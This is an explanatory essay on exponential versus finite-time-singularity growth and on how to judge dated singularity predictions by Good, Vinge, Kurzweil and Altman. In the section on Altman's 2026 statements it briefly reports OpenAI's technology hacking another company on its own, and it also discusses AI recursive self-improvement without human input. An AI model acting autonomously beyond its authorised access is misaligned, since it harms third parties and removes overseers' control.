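# Exponential growth and singularities: why fast growth stays finite, and how to judge a predicted singularity date

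## Exponential growth, doubling times and infinity

A quantity grows exponentially when its increase at each moment is proportional to its size, so that it doubles at regular intervals. Savings at compound interest grow this way, and so does the number of infected people early in an epidemic. Computing power has also grown exponentially for decades, and from that record some writers have predicted a technological singularity, a turning point brought about by machines more intelligent than people. The futurist Ray Kurzweil made the best-known prediction in a 2005 book. He expected AI to reach human-level intelligence around 2029, and humans and computers to essentially merge around 2045 (Fortune, 2026).

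Even if nothing stops exponential growth, it never reaches infinity on any date, however steep the curve becomes. People may be more likely to believe that it must because "singularity" is also a term in mathematics, where it can mean a point at which a quantity becomes infinite.

### Growth rate and doubling time

A quantity's growth rate is its increase per unit of time divided by its current size. A town of 50,000 people that gains 5,000 in a year has a growth rate of 10% a year. A quantity grows exponentially when its growth rate stays constant, so the absolute increase gets larger as the quantity does.

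Exponential growth can be slow, although people often use "exponential" to mean "fast". In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten compares two quantities that grow exponentially at different rates. A bank account that earns 1% a year takes about 70 years to double. The speed and capacity of computers, by a common rule of thumb, double every 18 months, or grow by about 60% a year. At that rate, they double about 33 times in 50 years, roughly a ten-billion-fold increase.

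In symbols, let x be the size of the quantity, t the time, and x' the slope of x, meaning its increase per unit of time at a given instant. A constant growth rate k means that x'/x = k, or

x' = kx.

Calculus supplies the step from this equation to a formula for x. The slope of the natural logarithm of x, written ln x, is always x'/x. Here that slope is the constant k, so ln x climbs in a straight line from its starting value:

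ln x(t) = ln x0 + kt,

where x0 is the size at time 0. To undo the logarithm, raise the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each side:

x(t) = x0·e^(kt).

This is the standard solution, given for example on UT Austin's course page *Exponential Growth and Decay*. The quantity has doubled when e^(kT) = 2, so the doubling time T is ln 2/k, or about 0.693/k. This doesn't depend on the starting size or the date, so an exponentially growing quantity takes as long to go from one million to two million as from one to two. The formula also explains the rule of thumb that 70 divided by the yearly percentage growth gives the doubling time in years.

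The constant k is the growth rate at an instant. The percentage growth over a full year is somewhat higher than k, because what the quantity gains in January itself grows until December. A quantity that doubles every year grows by 100% over the year, but its k is 0.693, or 69.3% per year.

### Every level has a date, infinity has none

A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after 10 years, about a million after 20, and about 1.3×10^30 after 100. If the quantity is a mass in grams, it exceeds the mass of the Earth (about 6×10^27 grams) during the 93rd year.

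A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches any finite level L after log2(L) years. It takes about 332 years to reach a 1 followed by 100 zeros, and about 3,322 years to reach a 1 followed by 1,000 zeros. But there is no year by which it has passed every finite level, because in any year T its value is 2^T, which is finite, and it needs another year to reach twice that. The mistaken belief in an exponential singularity comes from assuming that because the quantity passes each level by some date, there must be one date by which it has passed them all.

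The curve also never becomes vertical, because its slope is kx, a fixed number times a finite one. In year 100 of the example the slope is about 8.8×10^29 a year, but that is still 0.693 times the quantity's size, as it was at the start. NYU's *Blow-up* (2026), a set of course notes on differential equations, points out that the solutions of linear equations, including x' = kx, stay finite for all t.

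### The missing knee

On an ordinary chart, exponential growth looks almost flat and then turns sharply upward. The bend, which people call the "knee" of the curve and tend to find close to the present, is an effect of how the chart is drawn. In the yearly-doubling example, the curve reaches a tenth of the chart's full height 3.3 years before the right-hand edge, because 3.3 doublings multiply a quantity by ten. Growth therefore appears to take off around year 17 on a chart that ends in year 20, and around year 97 on one that ends in year 100, where the value at year 17 is indistinguishable from zero. Rescaling the chart keeps the curve's shape and only shifts it in time. For example, dividing every value by 1,024 turns 2^t into 2^(t − 10), which is the same curve shifted ten years to the right.

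Kurzweil wrote of technologies approaching the knee, or bend, in their growth curves. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the physicist and forecaster Modis (2012) objects that this bend disappears on a logarithmic plot. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. Since ln x = ln x0 + kt, an exponential drawn against such an axis is a straight line, with no point that stands out as a knee.

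Kevin Kelly's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay he posted on his website The Technium in 2006 and reposted twenty years later, bases a general objection on the missing knee. Kelly argues that if the singularity is the place where the curve looks vertical, it appears wherever the chart ends, and an observer in any earlier period of exponential growth would have seen it just ahead. He reproduces a series of charts by Philip Winston to illustrate this. The first shows progress becoming vertical in 30 years. Extending the same curve by ten years flattens that vertical stretch and produces a new one at the new edge.

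Kelly's essay says that a "log-log" graph turns an exponential into a straight line, but that requires a logarithmic axis for size and an ordinary one for time. The mistake matters because he also relies on a chart of Kurzweil's in which both axes are logarithmic and time is measured in years before the present. The journalist Kevin Drum had extended the chart's line to the current day, and the singularity seemed to be arriving at that moment. Any chart of this kind will give the same result, whatever year it is drawn, because a logarithmic axis has no zero and the present therefore lies infinitely far along it.

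Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, rejected Drum's extension on these grounds. He accepted the main point, that an exponential looks the same everywhere, and added that he had never meant the singularity to be a point of infinity. In his view, the effect on the world changes along the curve. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, it interested a few thousand scientists. Ten years later, three more doublings took the network from 10 million nodes to 80 million. The two episodes look identical on a logarithmic chart, but only the later one transformed ordinary life.

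Both men are partly right. Kelly's argument rules out any date read off the shape of an exponential curve. It does not affect a forecast that a quantity will reach a stated level, such as a certain number of calculations per second for a thousand dollars, because that level stays the same when the chart's scale changes. Such a forecast can still fail, because the growth rate changes or because nothing much happens at the chosen level, but it does identify a particular date. Both sides now acknowledge the illusion. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post of June 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, writes that exponential progress appears vertical when one looks forward and flat when one looks back, though "it's one smooth curve".

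### Growth that does reach infinity

Some growth equations do have a date built into them. A finite-time singularity is a date t* before which a modelled quantity exceeds every finite level. The simplest formula with this property is

x(t) = C/(t* − t),

where C is a constant. As t approaches t* the denominator shrinks towards zero and x grows without bound. Growth of this form, or of a power of it, is hyperbolic growth. The NYU notes work through the equation x' = x² with a starting value of 1/3, whose solution is 1/(3 − t). It equals 1 at t = 2, 10 at t = 2.9 and 1,000 at t = 2.999. The growth rate x'/x is here equal to x itself, so it rises as the quantity rises, whereas in exponential growth it stays put.

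The difference is clear from the doubling times. C/(t* − t) doubles whenever the remaining time, t* − t, halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. *Financial bubbles* (2014) gives the example of a population that first grows by 2% a year and whose growth rate doubles each time its size does. The first doubling takes 34.65 years, the second 17.33 and the third 8.66, and the infinite series of doublings takes 69.3 years in total. An exponential with a constant doubling time of 34.65 years only quadruples in that period.

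| Years from the start | Each doubling takes half as long as the last | Exponential, doubling every 34.65 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 34.65 | 2 | 2 |
| 51.98 | 4 | 2.83 |
| 60.64 | 8 | 3.36 |
| 69.23 | 1,024 | 3.99 |
| 69.3 | no finite value | 4 |

For the first 35 years the two columns are hard to tell apart. Shrinking doubling times alone do not guarantee a singularity. If successive doublings take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, so the quantity is finite at every date. Such growth is super-exponential, which means it eventually overtakes every exponential, but it has no singularity. An integral test called the blow-up condition distinguishes super-exponential growth that reaches a singularity from growth that does not.

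Felten doubts that the distinction has much application, because he thinks virtually nothing in nature or society grows super-exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on the post that human population once grew by 0.001% a year, then by 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. Historical figures support Christiano's objection. Johansen and Sornette (2001) report in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* that the population took more than 1,600 years to double from 300 million to 600 million, but only 47 years, from 1927 to 1974, to double from two billion to four. Christiano did not expect growth rates to rise forever. He asked whether the economy has room to reach growth of 10% or 100% a year, which most people would count as a singularity even though both rates are finite.

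Much real growth follows a third path, the logistic curve, which starts out like an exponential, then slows and levels off as it approaches a ceiling K. Modis describes its rate of growth as proportional both to the growth already accomplished and to the growth that remains.

### What a singularity in a model means

No population or computer can become infinite, so an equation that predicts infinity at t* must stop describing its subject before then. The NYU notes draw this conclusion. In their example, x' = x² allows a positive quantity only to increase, yet the formula 1/(3 − t) gives −1 at t = 4, after the predicted infinity at t = 3. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, has the whole universe starting from an infinitely small point. Live Science's *What is a singularity?* explains that physicists similarly take this singularity as a sign that the theory is incomplete.

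The date of a singularity may still mean something. Suppose a ball bounces for one second, then for half a second, then for a quarter, and so on. In the idealised model it bounces infinitely often within two seconds, and its bounces per second go to infinity. A real ball bounces only a finite number of times, but it does come to rest at about that time. Eggers and Fontelos (2008), in *The role of self-similarity in singularities of PDE's*, find the same pattern in equations for flowing liquids and other continuous media. A singularity there often coincides with a physical event, such as the formation of a jet. In other cases it is a sign that the equation lacks some essential physics, though it may still correspond to a real event. Johansen and Sornette go further and hold that singularities, though never present in reality, foreshadow an abrupt change of regime. Eggers and Fontelos's more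 cautious view is safer for populations and economies, because a growth curve fitted to historical figures lacks the well-tested laws behind an equation for a liquid and may yield a t* at which nothing happens.

Economists, by contrast, have often excluded equations whose solutions become infinite in finite time from the start. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, cites work on the growth of knowledge that rejects any model in which knowledge becomes infinite in this way. He thinks this is too strict, because an abstract model can be useful without holding for all time. A model with a singularity can fit present and near-future growth accurately before it leaves the range where it applies. On that view, a singularity at time t* is no reason to discard the model, but the model must stop being valid by t* at the latest.

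An exponential model has no date at which its solution becomes infinite, but it can fail just as completely as a model that does. The equation for the gram that doubles every year still gives a finite mass in year 93, but that mass is greater than that of the Earth, which would have to supply the material.

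## Working out what a dated claim asserts

Someone who predicts a singularity in a given year may mean one of three things: that some quantity becomes infinite that year (an infinity claim), that a smoothly growing quantity passes a level the forecaster has chosen, such as the computing power of a human brain (a threshold claim), or that nobody can foresee what happens after that year (a horizon claim).

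Infinity, threshold and horizon claims go wrong in different ways. An infinity claim depends on its growth equation. One well-known formula for world population, for example, becomes infinite on 13 November 2026. An exponential trend doesn't support a claim of this kind. A threshold claim concerns a finite level, which an exponential does reach, so the doubts are about whether the trend will last and whether the level matters. A horizon claim is about what people can know. No growth curve has a point at which forecasting stops, so the date must come from elsewhere, usually from an event that the forecaster expects to make the future unpredictable.

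The meanings of "singularity" were already mixed in the 1950s, when the mathematician John von Neumann talked about accelerating technology with his colleague Stan Ulam. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes Ulam's paraphrase, in which progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The word comes from mathematics, but here it describes a break in history, and von Neumann gave no date for it.

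### Good and Vinge

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

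This is a threshold claim. It gives a date for building a machine that meets a stated standard, and the argument involves no growth equation or infinity. The century ended without such a machine, so the date was wrong, but the conditional part of the argument (if someone builds it, an explosion follows) is unaffected. Good also thought that people could see little of what lay past the threshold. In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he declines to guess what design principles the later machines will devise, and in a passage in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he expects the explosion to transform society "in an unimaginable way".

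Vernor Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, defined the singularity by that inability to see ahead, calling it "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He argues by analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, but people can run through possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argues that minds that did this at much higher speeds would differ from us as radically as we differ from the lower animals. He reports that science-fiction writers had already found that their most careful extrapolations ended in something unknowable.

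His date, however, is for a threshold, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence through technology. Vinge expected this within thirty years, largely because computer hardware was steadily improving. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the past thirty years, so Vinge committed himself to a range, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The argument therefore has two steps, from better hardware to superhuman intelligence and from superhuman intelligence to the failure of prediction, and either could be wrong even if the other were right. Vinge acknowledged that the first step was weak, since he thought that writing the software would involve many false starts and that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He also said that if no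 singularity was coming, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex chips.

### Kurzweil's finite singularity

Kurzweil's prediction is easily mistaken for a claim that progress will become infinite. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter critical of his forecasts, traces the word "singularity" to functions that break down by going to infinity, and identifies the function in his case as the rate of progress. Some of Kurzweil's wording in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) encourages this reading. He wrote that growth would "appear to explode into infinity" and called the singularity the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth.

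But in the same essay, Kurzweil added that the growth rates remain mathematically finite, though extraordinarily large. He repeated the point in *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he called "singularity" a metaphor and stated that exponential growth does not imply infinity.

The metaphor stands for a horizon. In *A singularity q + a* (2005), Kurzweil places the singularity at the point where technical progress becomes too fast for unenhanced human intelligence to follow. His version is milder than Vinge's, because he holds that people can already make meaningful statements about life afterwards and will enhance their own minds quickly enough to adapt. His horizon exists only for people as they are now, and he dates it by a threshold in computing power.

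### How Kurzweil gets 2045

Kurzweil's calculation of the 2045 date in *The Singularity Is Near* takes about a page. The quantity is the computing power the world produces in a year, in calculations per second (cps). The trend is the amount of computing a thousand dollars will buy, and the threshold is a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He puts that capacity at about 10^26 cps, or ten billion brains at 10^16 cps each.

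He expects the world to spend about a trillion dollars a year on computation by 2030, or a billion lots of a thousand dollars. In the early 2030s, by his projection, each lot buys 10^17 cps, and by the mid-2040s it buys 10^26. The yearly totals are then

early 2030s: 10^9 × 10^17 = 10^26 cps,

mid-2040s: 10^9 × 10^26 = 10^35 cps.

Kurzweil projects that in the early 2030s the world will produce as much new computing power each year as all human brains have. He does not call this the singularity because he thinks it will not yet profoundly expand human intelligence. He sets the date at 2045 because he expects the yearly output to be a billion times larger by the mid-2040s.

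This calculation requires a billionfold rise between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, which is about 30 doublings, or one every five or six months. Kurzweil gave the pace in 2005 as about one doubling a year, which he converted to a factor of a billion in thirty years. At that pace, the threshold would be reached in the early 2060s. The mid-2040s date depends on the growth rate itself rising over time, a pattern called double-exponential growth. Kurzweil also mentions a higher figure for the early 2030s, 10^20 cps for a thousand dollars, which specialised chips and spare capacity on the internet might provide. Even from that starting point, a doubling would be needed about every eight months.

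In his later book, Kurzweil reports that an inflation-adjusted dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he was writing as it had in 2005. That is 13.5 doublings in roughly 18 years, or one every 16 months. He concludes that the singularity is still on schedule. But by his own figures, growth was slower than a doubling a year, and it would have to become much faster for the singularity to arrive in 2045.

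AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a reconstruction of the argument by a group that studies AI forecasts, finds further gaps. Kurzweil counts the hardware made in a year, but the comparison with human brains requires counting all the hardware in use. This matters little if machines last only a few years. The gap in software is more serious. Kurzweil accepts elsewhere in the book that hardware is not sufficient, and expects the missing knowledge to come from brain research, which he believes is also growing exponentially. In *The Six Epochs* he predicts effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. AI Impacts objects that the argument behind this prediction shows only that the knowledge is growing fast in some sense. The argument does not measure that growth in years or compare it with hardware progress, so it is unclear whether the software would be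 ready in time.

The most damaging objection is to the threshold of a billion. AI Impacts sees no reason why machines equal to all of humanity would leave the world largely undisturbed in the early 2030s, while machines a billion times more powerful would transform it in the 2040s. The threshold might instead be an upper limit, a level by which something disruptive should already have happened. But 2045 would then be the latest date for the transformation, which is not what Kurzweil predicted.

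### How far the date moves with the threshold

The effect of choosing another threshold is simple to calculate. Suppose a quantity starts at x0 and doubles every T years, so that x(t) = x0·2^(t/T). It reaches a level L at time

t = T·log2(L/x0).

If the right level was really F times L, replace L by F·L. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the date moves by

T·log2(F).

If a quantity doubles every year, a threshold wrong by a factor of ten moves the date by 3.3 years. A thousandfold error moves it by ten years, and a millionfold error moves it by twenty.

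Kurzweil relies on this in his defence. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously, and in his 2005 book he mentions that imitating every neuron in full detail would require 10^19 cps, a thousand times the 10^16 he uses. He had already answered in 2001 that such errors move a prediction by relatively few years, about six for a factor of 100. He is right, and this is an advantage of forecasting from an exponential trend.

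The same arithmetic has a less welcome consequence. A forecaster who can choose among thresholds that differ by many powers of ten can choose among dates that differ by decades. The 2001 essay lists four milestones on a single projected curve:

| Computing power equal to | Price | Year |
|---|---|---|
| one human brain | $1,000 | 2023 |
| one human brain | one cent | 2037 |
| all human brains | $1,000 | 2049 |
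| all human brains | one cent | 2059 |

Any of these could be called the moment when machines overtake people, and the first and last are 36 years apart. The curve runs through all four without a bend or a jump, so it gives no reason to prefer one. Kurzweil also changed the threshold between books but kept the date. In 2005 he wrote that the machines of 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. In 2024 he wrote of people augmenting themselves with "millions of times" the computational power that biology gave them. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, but if they did, lowering the threshold from a billion to a few million would make the date about eight years earlier, at one doubling a year.

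Errors in the doubling time are worse, because they apply to every doubling in the wait. Thirty doublings take 30 years at one a year and 40 years at one every 16 months. A longer doubling time also widens any disagreement about when the threshold will be reached. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop where a few participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain, while a few others suspected they fell short by a factor of as much as ten billion. The estimates differ by a factor of ten million, or 23 doublings. That is 23 years if computers double in power every year, and 35 years if they take 18 months. A gap of 35 years is longer than the whole period in which Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to appear.

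### Felten's argument and the replies

Felten's argument that the singularity is not a singularity addresses claims that growth will become infinite. In his Princeton CITP post, he treats the theory as a claim about how fast machine intelligence will grow. The rate of improvement could become infinite on some date only if the doubling time shrank to zero, and he knows of no theoretical basis for expecting that. He therefore finds it hard to see how the AI singularity could be a true mathematical one, and he leaves the question of what else it might be to later posts.

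This refutes anyone who infers an infinity from an exponential trend, but not Good, Vinge or Kurzweil, none of whom predicted an infinity. Several readers made a similar point under the post. Marcelo Lima understood the singularity as the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and can go on to build ever more intelligent machines, whatever the speed of growth. Sergey Vershinin called the threshold qualitative, because software that could solve any problem without human guidance would make possible something that is impossible now.

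A threshold can matter greatly even on a smooth curve. Suppose a river rises by the same amount every hour and floods a town when it tops the levee. A chart of the water level shows nothing unusual at that hour. To predict the flood, someone has to know the height of the levee, which can't be worked out from the river's rise.

Predictions about AI also need a threshold that matters, like the top of a levee for a rising river. Good has one, because a machine that designs better machines would take over a job that until then only people could do. But nobody can mark "all the intellectual activities of any man" on a chart of computing power, so his argument does not yield a date. Kurzweil's billionfold level is easy to mark on such a chart, but he lacks a reason why a billion should matter more than a thousand or a trillion.

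If the speed of growth is irrelevant, as Lima's reply implies, machines could surpass people and then improve by only 2% a year, which would be a historic event but hardly an explosion. Good's argument has the same gap. He says that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he doesn't show that each machine would improve on the last by enough, or quickly enough. Felten was therefore right to ask about growth rates, even though an explosion doesn't require an infinite one.

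### Altman's statements in 2025 and 2026

Recent announcements from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, are harder to classify because they seldom include a quantity. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". The event horizon of a black hole is the boundary beyond which an outside observer can see nothing, so the image suggests a horizon claim. Fortune (2025) read it as a threshold claim, that AI had begun to improve itself. Neither reading fits the post very well, because Altman goes on to remark how little daily life had changed.

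By July 2026 Altman was saying that the singularity had arrived. According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), he spoke days after OpenAI's technology had hacked another company on its own. This is a threshold claim without a stated threshold. Mullick (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’ era*, reports that experts disagreed about whether AI had got that far, and they had no agreed measure for settling it.

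Then, on a podcast released on 6 December 2026, Altman said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". Within eighteen months he had said humanity was past the event horizon, in the singularity, and just short of it. He may have meant something different each time, but a listener cannot tell. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, notes that the term has no agreed measurable threshold and no set date.

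The December interview is nevertheless the clearest of the three, because Altman explained what he thought people would be unable to predict. Sanders reports that Altman finds it hard to have a strong intuition about what models much smarter than people could do, or how quickly. Altman wants governments to limit how intelligent AI may become relative to people, so that people can still understand and predict the future well. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, adds that Altman wants AI laboratories to agree on common limits to how fast AI improves itself. This is a horizon claim, but an unusual one, because governments and companies can postpone the horizon, so it has no fixed date.

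Altman also said he was not very confident that nothing would go wrong for people if his industry did "push the button on full RSI". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself more capable without human input. Full RSI comes closest in these statements to a threshold that someone could date, because an observer could check whether an AI company's research still depends on its human researchers.

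## Testing whether a growth equation reaches infinity

The date in an infinity claim stands or falls with the growth equation behind it. For a quantity that grows continuously, at a speed that depends only on its present size, a single integral shows whether the equation has such a date and when it falls. Write the equation as

x' = f(x),

where f is the rule that gives the yearly increase at each size x. In exponential growth the rule is f(x) = kx.

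### Adding up the time to climb

At size x the quantity gains f(x) a year, so it needs dx/f(x) years to gain a further small amount dx, just as a car at 60 miles an hour needs a sixtieth of an hour for each mile. The time to climb from x0 to a higher level X is the sum of all these small times:

t(X) = ∫ dx/f(x), taken from x0 to X.

Letting X increase without limit gives the time to infinity:

t* = ∫ dx/f(x), taken from x0 to ∞.

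A quantity can grow without limit in a finite time if it speeds up so much that the later stretches of growth take almost no time. It then exceeds every finite level before a finite date, t*. If the times for all the stretches add up to infinity, there is no such date.

*Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (Ichida, 2026) states this as a theorem. When f is positive and reasonably smooth from x0 upwards, the solution becomes infinite in finite time if and only if the integral is finite, and the integral gives the date. Mathematicians call the criterion Osgood's test, as in *A generalization of Osgood's test and a comparison criterion for integral equations* (2010). In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord derives it from the climbing time in the same way and calls it the blow-up condition, the name used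 here. He also notes that f has to stay positive all the way up. If f drops to zero at some level, growth stops there, whatever its values at higher levels.

In terms of doublings, the condition is the one met earlier: the doubling times must shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite.

### Growth exponents above 1

Many growth models use a power of x for f:

x' = kx^p.

The power p, called the growth exponent, measures how strongly the yearly increase depends on x. Doubling x multiplies the yearly increase by 2^p. With p = 1, the increase doubles too, so the growth rate stays constant. With p = 2, the increase quadruples, so the growth rate doubles.

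The blow-up condition asks for the integral of 1/(kx^p). For any p other than 1, the antiderivative is

−1/((p − 1)·k·x^(p−1)).

If p is above 1, this expression shrinks to zero as x goes to infinity, and only its value at the starting point remains:

t* = 1/((p − 1)·k·x0^(p−1)).

If p = 1, the antiderivative is (ln x)/k, which increases without limit as x grows, so there is no singularity date. Exponents below 1 give even slower growth. With p = 1/2, the quantity eventually grows like the square of the elapsed time, and with p = 0 it grows linearly.

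The formula for t* is simpler than it looks, because k·x0^(p−1) is just the growth rate at the start. So

t* = 1/((p − 1) × starting growth rate).

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and initially grows at 10% a year, so that k = 0.1. With p = 2, it becomes infinite after 1/(1 × 0.1) = 10 years. The solution is 10/(10 − t), which is 2 at year 5, 10 at year 9 and 100 at year 9.9. Successive doublings take 5 years, 2.5 years, 1.25 years and so on, which add up to 10 years. An exponential with the same starting value and initial growth rate reaches only 2.7 by year 10. With p = 1.1, the quantity becomes infinite at year 100, and with p = 1.01, at year 1,000.

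| Year | p = 1 (exponential) | p = 1.01 | p = 1.1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 2.47 | 2.57 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.72 | 2.73 | 2.87 | infinite |
| 50 | 148 | 169 | 1,024 | |
| 100 | 22,000 | 37,600 | infinite | |
| 1,000 | 2.7×10^43 | infinite | | |

At year 10, the first three columns are within about 6% of one another, but one quantity becomes infinite 90 years later, another 990 years later, and the third never does. This makes p hard to estimate from a short record.

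An exponent even slightly above 1 produces a singularity because the doubling times add up to a finite total. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(p−1), so each doubling time is a fixed fraction of the one before. With p = 1.1, the first doubling takes 6.7 years, against 6.9 for the exponential, and every later one is about 7% shorter than the one before. In a short note, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n and found a singularity at time n, with k and the starting value both set to 1. As n increases, the exponent approaches 1 and the singularity comes later, but it "never actually goes away".

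The formula assumes that the growth rate rises smoothly with size. In the earlier example, the population grows by 2% a year until it has doubled, and only then does the rate jump to 4%. The doublings take 69.3 years in total. If the growth rate instead rises continuously in proportion to the population, p is 2 and the equation reaches infinity after 1/0.02 = 50 years.

How much of the growth happens just before t* also depends on p. Suppose the quantity in the table is a mass in grams. With p = 2, it passes the mass of the Earth a tiny fraction of a second before year 10. With p = 1.01, it does so after about 472 years, more than five centuries before its singularity. Both equations must fail before t*, but the second must fail centuries before, so its singularity date has almost no meaning.

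### Faster than exponential, yet always finite

*Numerical integration of blow-up problems on the basis of non-local transformations* (2017) gives two shortcuts that often make the integral unnecessary. A singularity requires the growth rate, f(x)/x, to increase without limit as x does. A singularity is certain if f(x) increases at least as fast as x raised to some power greater than 1. These shortcuts don't settle equations whose growth rate rises without limit but more slowly than any positive power of x.

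Moravec found an equation of this kind that does not reach infinity. With the growth rate again starting at 10%, it is

x' = 0.1x(1 + ln x).

Every doubling adds the same amount, 6.9 percentage points, to the growth rate. The equation is easiest to solve through the logarithm. Let u = ln x. The slope of ln x is the growth rate, so

u' = 0.1(1 + u),

which means that 1 + u itself grows exponentially. Starting from x = 1, where u = 0, this gives 1 + u = e^(0.1t), and therefore

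x(t) = exp(e^(0.1t) − 1).

This is double-exponential growth, an exponential whose exponent grows exponentially. The quantity is about 5.6 at year 10, 600 at year 20, 200 million at year 30 and 10^64 at year 50. The first three doublings take 5.3, 3.4 and 2.6 years. Later doubling times shrink like the terms of the earlier series 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, whose sum has no limit, so the quantity is finite in every year.

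Kurzweil's mid-2040s date relies on double-exponential growth, so his projected curve has no singularity in the mathematical sense. Sandberg describes the underlying model as one in which technology and world knowledge each grow in proportion to the other, which alone would give exponential growth, while the resources for computing grow exponentially regardless of knowledge. Sandberg finds it unclear why those resources should not depend on knowledge too. If they rise as any positive power of knowledge, the growth exponent exceeds 1 and the model reaches infinity at a finite date. But if they rise only as 1 plus the logarithm of knowledge, the result is Moravec's equation, which has no finite-time singularity. Sandberg's claim that any positive feedback of this sort would produce one is therefore too strong.

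A rising growth rate therefore doesn't prove that there will be a singularity. Ord describes an AI capability that grows by 10% in one month, then 20%, then 30%. If that pattern continues, the capability after t months is e^(0.05t²) times its starting level. It multiplies by about 10^78 in five years, but it never becomes infinite.

An equation with a singularity can predict smaller values than one without until just before the singularity. At year 50, the quantity with p = 1.1 has reached 1,024, while the double exponential has reached 10^64. At year 99, one year before the singularity, the first is at 10^20 and the second at about 10^8,655. The first overtakes the second only in the last instant before year 100. A quantity's growth rates up to 2045 are therefore a better guide to how large it could be that year than whether its equation has a singularity.

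### Where the boundary runs

Squaring the factor 1 + ln x in Moravec's equation brings the singularity back. The logarithm u = ln x then obeys u' = 0.1(1 + u)², which is the p = 2 equation applied to 1 + u. So 1 + ln x equals 10/(10 − t), and x becomes infinite at year 10, the same date as for x' = 0.1x². At year 9, however, the hyperbola has reached only 10, while the new curve has reached about 8,100. Ord describes growth of this type as faster than any hyperbola but less explosive, because less of it happens in the final moment.

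The same trick works in general. When x goes to infinity so does ln x, and at the same time, so the test can be carried out on whichever is easier. An equation of the form x' = x(1 + ln x)^q has a singularity when q is above 1 and none when q is 1 or less. Taking logarithms of logarithms extends the result to a whole family, which Ord sets out as follows:

x' = x·log x grows as a double exponential,

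x' = x·log x·log log x grows as a triple exponential,

x' = x·log x·log log x·log log log x grows as a quadruple exponential,

and so on. (The starting value must be large enough for every factor to be positive. At x = 1, for instance, x·log x is zero and nothing grows, which is why Moravec's version has 1 + ln x.) None of these equations has a singularity, but each gains one if its last factor is raised to any power above 1. The list has no final member. Given any equation that just fails to reach infinity, a mathematician can construct a faster one that also fails.

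In an earlier note, *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), Moravec let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of its computers, and assumed that computers add to knowledge at a rate V. If each step in knowledge multiplies computer speed, then V = e^W, and W reaches infinity on a definite date. He thought that assumption too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. But W still reached infinity when he weakened the assumption to the exponential of the square root of W, or of the fourth root. The singularity disappeared only at V = W, which gives an ordinary exponential. This surprised him, because he had expected growth to stay finite for everything between V = W and V = W². He also guessed that equations just short of producing a singularity would grow too rapidly to compute. In his 2003 note, he replaced that guess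 with the double exponential, which a pocket calculator can handle for the first few decades.

Whether x' = f(x) reaches infinity depends on how f behaves at arbitrarily large x, so its behavior below any finite level can't settle the question. A quantity that starts at 1 could follow x' = 0.1x² until it reaches 1,000 at year 9.99, then keep the percentage growth rate it has at that point. Until year 9.99 it follows a hyperbola with a singularity at year 10, but afterwards it grows exponentially, doubling every two and a half days, and never becomes infinite. Conversely, a quantity could grow from 1 to 1,000 at a steady 10% a year over 69 years, then switch to p = 2 and become infinite ten years later.

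Whether an equation has a singularity can depend entirely on how it behaves at sizes larger than anything that could exist. For example, x' = x^1.001 has a singularity and x' = x·ln x does not, even though the second equation gives faster growth at every size from x = 3 up to about 10^3,960. Above that size the first equation gives faster growth, and the test depends only on those larger sizes.

### Is exponential growth a knife-edge case?

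In the power-law equation, growth is exponential only if p is exactly 1. If p is above 1, the quantity reaches infinity in finite time, and if p is below 1, its growth rate falls towards zero. Economists call this a knife-edge result, and Robert Solow used it to criticise a group of growth models that were then in fashion. Those models produced steady exponential growth from investment alone by assuming that output rises in strict proportion to capital, defined broadly enough to include skills and knowledge.

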